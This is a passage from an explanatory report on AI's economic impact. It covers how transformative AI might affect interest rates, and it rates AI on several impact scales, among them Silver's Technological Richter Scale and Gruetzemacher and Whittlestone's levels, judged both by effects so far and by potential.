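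Economists have proposed other explanations. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, so that the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that faster productivity growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

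The effect of transformative AI on interest rates also depends on the kind of growth it brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI's main benefit were a treatment that added twenty healthy years of life, for instance, people might save more now to afford it.

If investors expected a transformation, bond yields could rise or fall, so a fall doesn't show that they expect AI to matter little. Bond prices are useful evidence that investors take AI seriously, but we can't tell from them whether investors expect an impact as large as electricity's or a much larger one.

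### The levels that the evidence allows

The range of defensible levels depends mainly on whether AI is graded by its effects so far or by its potential.

| Scale | By effects so far | By potential |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Probably the lowest level | Middle or top level |
| Technological Richter Scale | 7 to low 8 | 8 to 10 |
| Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 | Below the modest scenario's 1.6% gain in GDP | Any of the three |
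| Davidson's explosive growth | Far below 30% a year | Possible, but disputed |

The lack of a rise in productivity counts against placing AI at the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale only if AI is judged by its effects so far, rather than its potential. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to have the features of a general purpose technology, and that large and lasting productivity effects are likely. There is therefore a strong case that AI has the potential to reach the middle level. The top level would require a radical change in measures of human progress, or the reversal of a trend that had seemed permanent. The record low in labour's share meets neither condition, since it continues an old trend.

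Silver's scale is harder to apply because productivity isn't its only criterion. A 6 seems too low for a technology that, in the AI100 panel's view, is reshaping the lives of billions of people. The panel also likens AI to the World Wide Web as a disruptive technology, and Silver puts the internet at 8. A low 8 is defensible if war, science and the loss of trust in recordings get the most weight. Someone who thinks an 8 requires disruption across the whole of society, including the factories where productivity has barely grown since 2019, would go no higher than 7.
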